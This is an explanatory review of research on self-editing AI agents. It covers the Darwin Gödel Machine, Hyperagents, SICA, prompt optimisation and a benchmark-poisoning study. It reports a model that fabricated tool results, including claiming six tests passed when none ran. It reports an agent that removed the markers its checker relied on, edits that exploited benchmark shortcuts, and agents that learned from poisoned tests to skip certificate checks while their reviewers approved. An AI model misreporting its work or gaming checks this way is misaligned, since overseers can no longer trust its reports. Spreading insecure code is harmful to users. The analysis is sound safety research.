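In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the language model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context included a long record of earlier tool use, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as plain text instead of running the command. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any.

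To detect this, the researchers made the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it actually used a tool. A model that imitated the record would copy the markers into its own text, so a checking function searched that text for them.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool use. If it managed that, and only then, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average across the tasks, so the maximum was 2. The agents couldn't see the checking functions while they edited themselves, and they were instructed not to change the markers.

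The system ran for 150 iterations. Version 96 scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting made-up tool use from the model's text.

Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two changes to the starting agent, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the markers and recorded tool use in another format, with the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The model then had no markers to copy, so the checking function couldn't detect invented results.

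The change looks like ordinary tidying and may have been made without any intention to cheat. A process that selects agents by score will favour such a change whatever the reason for it. Hiding the checking functions didn't prevent this change, but it probably made such exploits less common. The researchers found that agents exploited the score more often when they could see the functions, though they give no figures.

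The agent couldn't alter the checking function, but it could alter the code that produced the evidence the function checked. This is like the pump agent being unable to touch the overflow alarm but able to unplug the water sensor. In a safer design, the program that executes the commands would record tool use, outside the agent's code.

### Making the meta agent editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its tasks being programming tasks, because getting better at programming should also make an agent better at editing itself, while getting better at writing poetry, for example, might not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the *task agent*, which does the tasks, from the *meta agent*, which writes the changes. Both belong to one program, and the meta agent can edit all of it, including itself. Adding a third agent to improve the meta agent would instead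 leave the third agent fixed.

The first meta agent has a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and a single instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations remaining. It gets no instructions from a separate model about what to change.

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |
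| Code, tools and instructions for doing tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Code that carries out a change | Editable | Editable |
| Step that decides what to change | Fixed | Editable |
| Parent selection | Fixed | Fixed, except in one extra experiment |
| Tasks and evaluation | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of iterations | Fixed | Fixed |

The new system did about as well as the old one on programming, and its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The researchers also tested it on two other kinds of task. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns.

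The agents practised designing reward functions that make a robot walk forward, but in the final test they had to design one that would make it raise its body as high as possible. Directly rewarding height teaches the robot to stand tall. Hyperagents almost always found reward functions that taught it to jump, which gets it higher.

Each system worked on both kinds of task in the same run, for 100 iterations, and the researchers repeated each run five times. These are median scores on the final tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

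| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, frozen meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

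Hyperagents did significantly better than every other system except the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose fixed diagnosis step the researchers had rewritten to suit the new tasks. Hyperagents may still be better than that version, because with only five runs per system, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. But rewriting the instructions for that one step removed most of Hyperagents' advantage over the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

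### Learning to answer in the right format

The paper-review scores exaggerate the improvement. As Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, and one later version that accepted 99% of the papers had an accuracy of 49%. So the improvement in judging papers was probably closer to 20 percentage points than to 71.

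The frozen meta agent's score has the same problem. A score of 0.0 on 100 yes-or-no questions almost certainly means the answers were unusable, and a median of 0.0 means this happened in at least three of the five runs. Failing to fix the format in 100 iterations is a weakness in a meta agent, but it is little evidence of whether the frozen meta agent could have improved the reviewing itself.

The experiment's rules made such failures more damaging. During training, an agent that failed a short first test on either kind of task received zero for all the remaining tasks of both kinds, so a formatting fault in paper review could hide progress in robotics.

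The robotics scores are easier to interpret because the starting agent sometimes wrote a reward function that worked. There, the frozen meta agent achieved about half of the full system's gain. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed editor produced substantial improvement, but less than one that could change.

### Using the same meta agent on a new task

The meta agents gave themselves several tools without being asked. Some of these recorded the scores of successive versions and calculated whether they were rising, and others stored notes. In one run, the notes recorded that version 55 had judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, and that version 66 had overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers and judging only 52% correctly. The meta agent then wrote stricter criteria for the next version. Some meta agents also planned around the number of iterations left, trying large changes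 early and small repairs near the end.

To test whether such changes help more generally, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took agents from the paper review and robotics runs and gave them a new kind of task, grading solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. From each run they chose the agent whose descendants had improved on it most, giving less weight to improvements many generations later.

The meta agent then had 50 iterations to improve the task agent but couldn't keep any changes it made to itself. The researchers measured how much higher the best new task agent's test score was than the first one's. They also transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately to see which one mattered.

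| Part taken from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

When the researchers transferred only the meta agent, all five runs gained at least 0.55 on a kind of task that had played no part in its development. This is the best evidence in either paper that the part of a system that makes improvements can itself improve. Agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in a similar test. Their customised instructions belonged to the fixed diagnosis step, so the instructions couldn't be transferred with the agents.

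The format problem affects this result too, since the first task agent also scored 0.0 on maths grading because of its output format. Random guessing among the four possible grades would score about 0.25. Some of the transferred skill may just be the habit of reading the evaluation results and noticing that every answer has failed. That habit is useful to a meta agent, but a person could have supplied it in a one-sentence instruction. The original meta agent was easy to beat because it had only a single vague instruction.

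The advantage mostly disappeared when the meta agents could keep changing themselves. After 200 iterations, systems that started with a transferred agent reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720), and those that started with the original agent reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the earlier experience seems mainly to have saved time. Progress in these experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and the researchers don't claim to have shown accelerating or unlimited improvement.

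A meta agent allowed to change itself may still leave itself unchanged. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) tested Hyperagents on a task called Combat, with permission to modify all of the code. The run kept 80 proposals, none of which concerned the meta agent.

The same study applied Hyperagents' methods to another agent, DeepSeek Harness. When the system could change its improvement procedure, the resulting agent scored 1.326, compared with 1.207 when the procedure was fixed. The Hyperagents run that didn't change its meta agent scored higher than both, at 1.433. This shows that a good result didn't require changing the meta agent, but not that changing it was harmful, because that run started from different software.

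### Letting the system choose its parents

In an experiment reported in an appendix, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let the system edit its rule for choosing parents. The system began by choosing parents at random, and the newest agent's code could replace this rule. The researchers compared it with a system that always chose at random and one that used the usual hand-designed rule. The scores are averages over paper review and robotics, where the starting agent scored 0.030.

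| Parent selection | Median test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Designed by hand | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the system improved its selection rule. But the changes were sensible. Within the first few iterations of every run, the meta agent introduced a version of *upper confidence bound*, a well-known method that gives a bonus to options the system has rarely tried.

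In one version, the bonus was proportional to √(ln(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)), where *N* is the total number of children from all agents and *n* is the number from this agent. If *N* is 50, the square root is about 1.98 for an agent with no children and 0.63 for an agent with nine. The method dates from 2002 and was very likely in the language model's training data. Later rules added further bonuses, such as one for recent agents, and some increased exploration when progress slowed. The researchers suspect that this extra complexity made the rules too sensitive to work reliably.

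### Keeping the judge outside

Even when the system could choose its parents, it couldn't change the tasks or the scoring. These experiments therefore show that a meta agent can get better at raising a score that someone else controls, but they don't test whether a system can safely improve the standard it uses to judge itself.

*L3M* (2026) describes software for running self-improving agents. The software also stops the agent from changing the evaluation criteria, since the agent could otherwise raise its score by, for example, weakening the statement of a theorem it has to prove. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine that instead develops its evaluators along with its agents, because a fixed test may stop being useful as the agents get better.

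Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules of thumb, also depended on an outside judge. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, report Schmidhuber's criticism that much of its success depended on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The newer systems use benchmarks to judge results automatically, so they can try many more versions, but this removes a person who might notice that a high score is misleading.

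A fixed judge can also be a poor one, or someone can tamper with its tasks, a danger that *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines. Even without tampering, agents can learn a benchmark's peculiarities. One of the maths graders that Hyperagents produced had instructions that listed the share of solutions that should get each grade, including about 35% for full marks and 35% for none. These proportions can help a grader match the benchmark's grades more often without making it better at finding mistakes in proofs. The held-out test wouldn't reveal this, because its solutions came from the same collection as the training examples and probably had similar proportions of each grade.

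## Whether a self-edit repairs the failure that prompted it

The rising scores of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents don't show that the diagnoses behind the edits were good. The system might make helpful and harmful edits about equally often, whichever failure it starts from, and improve only because it builds on the helpful ones. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He used the system's public logs and new experiments to test whether the diagnoses or this selection explained the improvement.

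### Comparing one failure with the rest

When the system bases an edit on a failed task, it picks the task at random from those the parent failed. Suppose the parent failed 40 tasks and the new version solves five of them. If the choice of task had no influence on the edit, the chance that the chosen task is among those five is five in 40, or 12.5%. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of chosen tasks the edits would be expected to repair by luck. If the diagnoses help, the actual number should be higher.

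Rong He calls this advantage *directedness*. The biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück used a similar idea in 1943 to show that the mutations that make bacteria resistant to a virus arise whether or not the bacteria are exposed to it. The virus then kills the bacteria that lack those mutations.

The logs of six runs contain 145 edits that produced a working version, which then attempted the task whose failure had prompted the edit. Twelve of these edits repaired that task, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for these tasks and 11.6% for the parent versions' other failed tasks. The difference may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points.

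Ordinary significance tests can be unreliable here because later edits depend on earlier ones. Rong He therefore used a test that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that each edit will repair its chosen task. If the chance of a repair is 12.5%, for example, a bet might multiply the gambler's money by about 1.44 if the edit repairs the task and by 0.94 if it doesn't. If the choice of task makes no difference, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The gambler would have had 15 cents after all 145 edits.

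A simpler test would have had a 96% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage for the chosen tasks and a 72% chance of detecting a six-point advantage. The diagnoses could still have had a small effect.

Even though the system asks for general improvements, an edit that removes the cause of a failure should repair that failure more often than the others, unless they all have the same cause. If an agent's failures had ten equally common causes, a perfect diagnosis and repair would always fix the failure that prompted the edit, but only about a tenth of the others. With two causes it would fix about half of the others, and with one cause it would fix them all, so the failure that prompted the edit would be repaired no more often than the rest.

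The test therefore can't distinguish a useless diagnosis from one that finds a weakness behind every failure. In the main SWE-bench run, three failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of overwriting whole files. This may well be a good change, but the individual failures seem to have had little influence on it. But if such general improvements were common, the average edit should have raised the score noticeably.

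### Rising scores from edits that gain nothing on average

A typical edit in that run repaired about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average gain was 1.1 percentage points, but individual edits varied widely.

Selecting the best edits can turn this variation into progress, even when the average edit gains nothing. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks, and each edit is equally likely to gain six tasks or lose six. If the system tries four edits on the same agent, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one gains six. Five successful rounds, each starting from the best version so far, take the agent from 20 tasks to 50.

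Rong He simulated the SWE-bench runs on this assumption, using the system's own rules for choosing parents and the measured share of edits that produced working versions.

| Version of the system | Highest score in simulation, median (5–95% range) | Highest score observed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51% (37–65%) | 50% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 44% (31–59%) | 39% |
| No archive | 24% (23–27%) | 23% |

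The simulation shows that selection alone could explain the rise, though other causes may have contributed. It took the size of the edits' effects from the same runs, so some agreement with them is expected. The run without an archive gives more direct evidence because it never selected by score, and its best version scored only about three points above the starting agent. Under the simulation's assumptions, if edits had added more than about half a point on average, that version would very probably have scored higher.

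Rong He found no sign that higher-scoring agents made edits with larger gains, although the full system's lead over the fixed editor had seemed to suggest it. Self-editing did produce working versions more often. On SWE-bench, its success rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the fixed editor's fell from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% for self-editing and 23% for the fixed editor. The fixed editor was the starting agent, and it may have struggled as the code became less like its own. Self-editing would then help by giving the system more versions to choose from, even if each edit was no better targeted.

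Sometimes the system replaces the failed task with a goal that its designers wrote, such as submitting fewer empty answers. All eight versions that received this goal and worked well enough to measure submitted fewer empty answers. But edits with designer-written goals raised the overall score by only 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for edits based on the system's own diagnoses.

### When the editor sees the correct answer

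In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that writes the edit receives only a proposal from another model, not the failure itself. In Rong He's controlled experiments, the model that wrote the edit received the failure directly. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short list of instructions. It then received one of its wrong answers, chosen at random, with the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions.

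Some runs began with three sensible instructions. Others also included three bad rules, such as one to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten.

| | Sensible instructions | With bad rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the edit | 79.4% | 53.3% |
| Repair rate, failure shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Repair rate, other failures | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Share of right answers that the edit broke | 31% | 11% |
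| Average change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |

The edits clearly helped most with the failure shown, but they weren't improvements overall. With the sensible instructions, the model had 143 right answers and only 37 wrong ones, so to break even, an edit had to repair wrong answers at nearly four times the rate at which it broke right ones. More than half of the broken answers failed because of their length or format, often after the model had rewritten the instruction to ask for short reasoning and a final line starting "Answer:".

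The model could also misdiagnose a failure it had been shown. One bad rule required it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the marking program expected "5". None of the 12 edits prompted by such failures fixed the problem. Six of the model's diagnoses claimed that it had not followed the rule, when it had, and two edits made the rule firmer. The request to keep the format rules may have discouraged the model from removing this one, but when Rong He relaxed that request, only one of 11 edits fixed the problem.

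### When repairs carry over to new questions

A second study prevented the editor from changing the length and format instructions and tested the edits on unseen questions. It also changed the comparison so that, for the same target question, the model saw either its wrong answer to that question or its wrong answer to another question of the same type. Seeing the wrong answer to the target question raised the chance of correcting it by 20 percentage points for Qwen3-4B (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size from another family, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant.

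Qwen3-4B's edits raised its score on unseen questions by 2.2 to 4.4 points when the instructions contained a bad rounding rule and slightly lowered it when they didn't. Which failure the model saw made little difference. When it could rewrite all the instructions, the average gain was 1.3 points after it saw the target failure, 1.4 after another failure of the same type, and 1.0 after a failure of a different type. The feedback affected which question the model repaired but did not make the new instructions much better in general.

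The results were more encouraging for an agent that answered questions about an online shop by writing short programs. Rong He planted bugs in the functions these programs used, including one that made the agent read only the first page of a customer's orders. Feedback helped, but another failure of the same type was as useful as the target failure, because the two usually had the same cause.

When Rong He also restricted the edit to the function or instructions that needed changing, the agent gained 11.2 points on unseen questions, compared with 6.6 when it saw a different type of failure. The agent didn't have to find the faulty part, and finding it may have been much of the work. Even an agent without planted bugs gained 9.8 points by correcting habits such as comparing dollars with cents.

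Repeating the process helped only when there was a clear fault. Over eight rounds of editing, Qwen3-4B gained 13 to 15 points on unseen questions when it started from instructions that contained the rounding rule, but less than one point when it started from instructions without it. GEPA, an established program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on failures, produced similar gains to these with and without the rule. These experiments used small models and partly artificial faults, so larger models may be better at finding faults that nobody planted.

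### Prompts that improve after wrong feedback

If prompt rewriting works by correcting particular mistakes, false information about those mistakes should stop it from working. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. In the arithmetic problems, for example, they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to each correct answer before showing it to the model that rewrote the prompt.

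They found no significant loss of accuracy when the feedback contained wrong answers, although their tests could have missed small losses. Leaving the answers out did reduce accuracy on the logic puzzles in some settings. They suggest that rewriting mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or answer in a certain format, and seldom uses lessons from particular questions.

In one case, a false diagnosis improved a prompt. The logic puzzles ask who is lying, and the right answer is occasionally "unknown". A model acting as a critic wrongly claimed that one of these "unknown" puzzles had a definite solution. The next prompt told the model solving the puzzles never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles always have definite answers. That reason was false, but the instruction raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" too readily. A gate based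 only on the score would accept the edit along with its false explanation.

Melcer and colleagues also found that writing five new prompts at a time and keeping the best, if it improved on the old one, gave better results on the logic puzzles than accepting every new prompt. Writing one at a time and keeping it only if it was an improvement didn't help significantly, so the advantage seems to have come mainly from having more attempts.

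Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, removed the diagnosis. A model wrote new prompts after seeing random examples of the task, and a program kept whichever scored best. With GPT-4.1-mini, this method averaged 61.14% on six benchmarks, the same as GEPA, with fewer than half as many trials. GEPA scored higher on HotpotQA (65% to 59%), whose questions require combining facts from several documents, but giving the simpler method more trials reduced the gap to 1.3 points. Reading about failures may be more useful when an answer can go wrong at several steps, but most of these scores come from single runs, and GEPA differs from the simpler method in other ways.

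Selection can also make a prompt look much better than it is. On one benchmark, the simpler method's winning prompt scored 96.7% on the questions used to choose it and 51.5% on the final test. The more prompts a program tries on a small set of questions, the more likely the winner scored well by chance.

General advice can also suit one kind of task and harm another. Gong and Wen (2026) analysed 2,095 prompt revisions in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. Telling a model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of about six points on tasks that involve following a sequence of steps. The estimated effect on maths was negative but not significant. The contrast between tasks is tentative, because only two of the 60 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

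### Larger models editing their scaffolds

Some newer systems let a model rewrite its tools and memory as well as its instructions. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 do this for ten rounds on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Before testing each set of edits, the model listed the tasks it expected them to fix and those they might break.

| | GPT-5.4's predictions that came true | Random predictions that came true |
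|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model could predict well what its edits would repair but could barely predict what damage they would do. It does seem to have had some idea of what they would repair, but its advantage over an informed guess was much less than fivefold. The random predictions used for comparison covered all 89 tasks, and the agent already solved about 70% of them at the start. Guessing only among the failed tasks would be right roughly three times as often as guessing among all of them.

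The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on the tasks that guided the edits. The model's new memory alone raised the score to 75.3%, while its new instructions alone lowered it to 67.4%. On SWE-bench, which hadn't guided the edits, the finished scaffold scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the original.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the same method, using separate tasks for editing and testing. The average score of three models on 34 unseen tasks was 63.2% both before and after the edits. The paper also compared revising the scaffold with making five attempts using the original one, on the full set of tasks. Both methods had the same budget and could use the tasks' own tests to pick out successful attempts. Revising the scaffold solved 79.0% of the tasks, while five attempts with the original solved 82.0%.

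Even a gain on unseen questions can be misleading. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a multiple-choice maths benchmark. In 21 of its 35 practice questions, the correct option was the same stock statement, that one of the other options is right but a stronger result is provable. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 48.6 points by editing its scaffold to choose this option whenever it appeared. The edit removed a shared cause of failure and would also work on many of the test questions, because they contained the same option, but it did not improve the model's mathematics.

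Ding and colleagues examined 21 cases in which scaffold edits, made by the model itself or a stronger one, significantly raised the practice score. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for another 14%. The rest may include real improvements, especially in software engineering, where shortcuts explained little of the gain in most cases.

Self-editing did much better in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that players must work out without instructions. Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. It scored 77.5 on average, compared with 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and the same number of moves. The agents' edits included tools for comparing successive screens. The games give frequent, detailed feedback, and what an agent learns early in a game is useful later in the same game, so an edit doesn't have to help with unrelated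 tasks.

Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, found similar gains when DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote its own scaffold for moderately hard text games, including 39.3 points on BabyAI. On NetHack, a much harder game, its rewrites brought no improvement. The model made so little progress that its scores gave it almost nothing to learn from.

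## Self-editing agents improved on a poisoned benchmark

An agent that edits itself to raise its score will learn whatever its tests reward, and someone else may have written those tests. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, the security researchers Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno investigated whether an attacker could exploit this to make an agent write insecure code for its later users. The attacker supplies only a benchmark and does not tamper with the language model, the agent's original code or the users' tasks.

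The main flaw Roesner and Kohno studied was skipping the check of a website's certificate. When a program connects to a site over HTTPS, the site presents a digital certificate to confirm its identity. A program that doesn't check the certificate will still load the page, but it will also accept an impostor, who could read or alter the data. Programmers sometimes have a good reason to skip the check, such as when they connect to their own test server, whose certificate nobody else vouches for. The servers in the poisoned benchmark had certificates like this, so only code that skipped the check could pass. Roesner and Kohno also made a clean version with valid certificates for comparison.

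### How a test result becomes a standing instruction

An ordinary coding agent might write insecure code for these tasks, but it would start afresh on the next job. A self-editing agent can carry the lesson over:

1. The agent fails the tasks because its code checks certificates.
2. The part of the system that writes changes reads the failures and works out that skipping the check would fix them.
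3. It adds an instruction or a tool to the scaffold that skips the check.
4. The new version scores higher, so the system builds on it.
5. When a user later asks for code that connects to an ordinary website, the instruction or tool is still there, and the model uses it.

The third and fifth steps don't always happen, because the system may write a narrower instruction or the model may ignore a tool it doesn't need. But a narrow instruction isn't always enough. In one run, the instruction mentioned servers that sign their own certificates, and the model still skipped the check for a site with a valid certificate.

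### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Roesner and Kohno tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and a third system called SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) presented in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. SICA has no separate meta agent. The best version so far edits the code to produce the next one. To find the best version, the system calculates a utility from the share of tasks solved *p*, the cost in dollars *c* and the time in seconds *t*:

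*U* = 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − *c*/10) + 0.25(1 − *t*/300)

Costs above $10 count as $10, and the system stops the agent after 300 seconds and halves its utility. An agent that solves a problem in 120 seconds for $2 gets 0.85, and one that uses the same time and money but fails gets 0.35. The formula does not measure security, although Robeyns and colleagues suggest that developers could add safety tests to the benchmarks.

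In the original experiments, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%, but near the end of the run it fell from 44% to 27% before jumping to 53%. Robeyns and colleagues also noticed that later edits were often variations on early ideas.

SICA uses language models to supervise itself. An *overseer* checks whether the agent is stuck or has drifted from its task, and can stop it. The overseer is part of the code that SICA can edit, so it isn't an outside check. The version that Roesner and Kohno used also has a review committee of three model reviewers, with different instructions, that examine each proposed change before the agent makes it.

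### Insecure code on ordinary tasks

After each run, Roesner and Kohno gave the resulting agent ten ordinary tasks, three times each. The tasks involved connecting to public websites with valid certificates and gave the agent no reason to skip the certificate check. The table shows the number of insecure solutions out of 30 for each run.

| System | Language model | After poisoned benchmark | After clean benchmark |
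|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | Not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | Not reported |

The 30 solutions in each run came from a single agent, so the number of runs matters more than the number of solutions. Across SICA and Hyperagents, all five poisoned runs produced a contaminated agent and none of the four clean runs did. If the benchmark had made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. But Roesner and Kohno chose this flaw after preliminary tests of several others, so the results don't show how often poisoned benchmarks would work in general.

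The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack until the researchers changed its prompt. They removed the advice against changes that suit only particular tasks and encouraged the system to build tools that write frequently needed code. As far as the researchers know, the system's designers hadn't meant the advice as a security measure.

Even with the changed prompt, the result depended on the model. Qwen3.5-397B built tools that produced code without the check and used them in 59 of its 60 solutions. In one of its two runs, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that was unsafe by default, but it never used the tool on the ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built tools that were safe by default.

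Under SICA and Hyperagents, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote insecure code in all 90 of its solutions. A model that resists the attack in one scaffold may fail to resist it in another. We can't tell from the experiments which difference between the systems was responsible, partly because some models didn't work in all of them. For example, none of the open models that Roesner and Kohno tried could produce useful edits in Hyperagents.

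The flaw also appeared in larger tasks where the connection was a minor detail, such as fetching a user's picture or looking for a software update. The contaminated agents skipped the check in 101 of 105 solutions when the task description mentioned HTTPS, and in 92 of 105 when only the web address showed it. The systems' initial agents never skipped it. One contaminated Hyperagents agent skipped the check in a function named `secure_fetch`.

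Two other flaws carried over less consistently. One was skipping the signature check on a web token, a short message that can tell a website who its user is. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this in 43 of 48 solutions to ordinary tasks, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. The other was an unsafe way of loading configuration files. The Darwin Gödel Machine used it in all 30 solutions, while Hyperagents used a less dangerous but still risky method in 23, as did SICA in 9.

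Some flaws hardly spread. A benchmark that rewarded a secret way to extract all of a program's records contaminated only one run, in which the agent included this flaw in 12 of 30 solutions. In other cases, the model removed the flaw while generalising from the examples. After seeing code that ran untrusted formulas directly, gpt-oss-120b proposed a tool that would evaluate them safely.

### What the reviewers approved

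SICA's review committee examined the insecure instructions and allowed them. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three reviewers wanted a "universal and unconditional" instruction to skip the check. They objected on grounds of complexity and testing, not security.

In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent called its own rule of always skipping the check a "security anti-pattern" and proposed skipping it only when necessary. The committee only asked for simpler guidance, and the unconditional rule stayed in the final agent. Because skipping the check passed the poisoned tests, following the warning could have lowered the agent's score.

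Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer told to veto any proposal that raised a security issue. At first it approved the change, reasoning that the rule applied only to test environments and that the agent would fail there if it kept the check. The resulting agent wrote insecure code for half of the ordinary tasks. In the next generation, the reviewer objected and required the agent to try a normal connection first, skipping the check only if that failed. All the solutions to the ordinary tasks were then safe.

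This is a modest success from an experiment with one model. The rule the reviewer asked for also isn't safe as worded, because an impostor's bad certificate would make the first attempt fail and the program would then connect anyway.

The reviewers' main weakness was judging the change largely by whether it would help on the benchmark, much as the spell-checker judged its dictionary by looking words up in that dictionary. Using three reviewers didn't help because they all gave weight to the same misleading score. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that ignores the score. A conventional program that searches for disabled certificate checks would probably have caught this particular flaw. An attacker could try a subtler one, though getting the agent to adopt it might be harder.

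### Trying to remove the flaw

To find out whether the flaw would go away by itself, Roesner and Kohno took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep editing itself with different tests. The table shows how many of each agent's 30 solutions to ordinary tasks were insecure afterwards.

| Tests used for further editing | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
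| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect because code that skips the certificate check also works when the certificate is valid. Versions with and without the flaw get the same score, so the system has no basis for choosing the one without it.

The general security tests came from CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code works and is secure. Roesner and Kohno added a task about certificates. In keeping with the rest of CWEval, its description didn't mention security or HTTPS, and the program received the web address only when it ran. Without these cues, the agent often didn't use its insecure tool or instruction, and it passed the task about half the time. The ordinary tasks did include the cues, and the agent's code for them had the flaw.

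Only the tests designed with knowledge of the flaw made a real difference, and they removed it completely in just one system, Hyperagents, which deleted the instruction. The Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and sometimes still used it. SICA rewrote its instruction to check certificates by default and skip the check only for servers with self-signed certificates. Roesner and Kohno count this as partial removal because the remaining text could still influence later code. But the new instruction is close to what a careful programmer would do, so SICA's result may be better than "partial" suggests.

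These tests of persistence were fairly short. The runs on clean tests and general security tests totaled about 38 generations, and none removed the flaw. If each generation had a 5% chance of dropping it by accident, there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing no loss in 38 generations, but only an 8% chance that an agent would keep the flaw for 50. The flaw might therefore disappear in a longer run, though anyone using the agent in the meantime would get insecure code.

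### Comparison with Thompson's compiler

Like Thompson's compiler, a contaminated agent can pass a flaw to its successors even after the attacker is gone, but the two cases differ in most other respects.

| | Thompson's compiler | Contaminated agent |
|---|---|---|
| How the flaw gets in | An attacker changes the compiler | An attacker supplies tests, and the agent writes the flaw |
| Where the flaw is | In the binary, not in the source | In readable code or instructions |
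| Why the next version has it | The compiler inserts it again | The next version is an edited copy, and nothing prompts the system to delete it |
| What clean material does | Clean source code doesn't remove it | Clean tests don't remove it |
| What happens if someone deletes the visible text | The flaw survives | The flaw is probably gone, unless later tests reward it again |
| How reliably it works | Every time, if the compiler recognises the source | It depends on the flaw, the model and the scaffold |

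The most important difference is how the flaw persists. Thompson's code actively restores itself, whereas the contaminated agents kept their flaw because nothing pushed them to remove it. When tests did penalise the flaw, Hyperagents deleted it and didn't put it back.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *EVOMAL* that coding agents can copy harmful code from existing tools into new ones, and that the copies can remain after someone removes the originals.

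### The answer key in the version history

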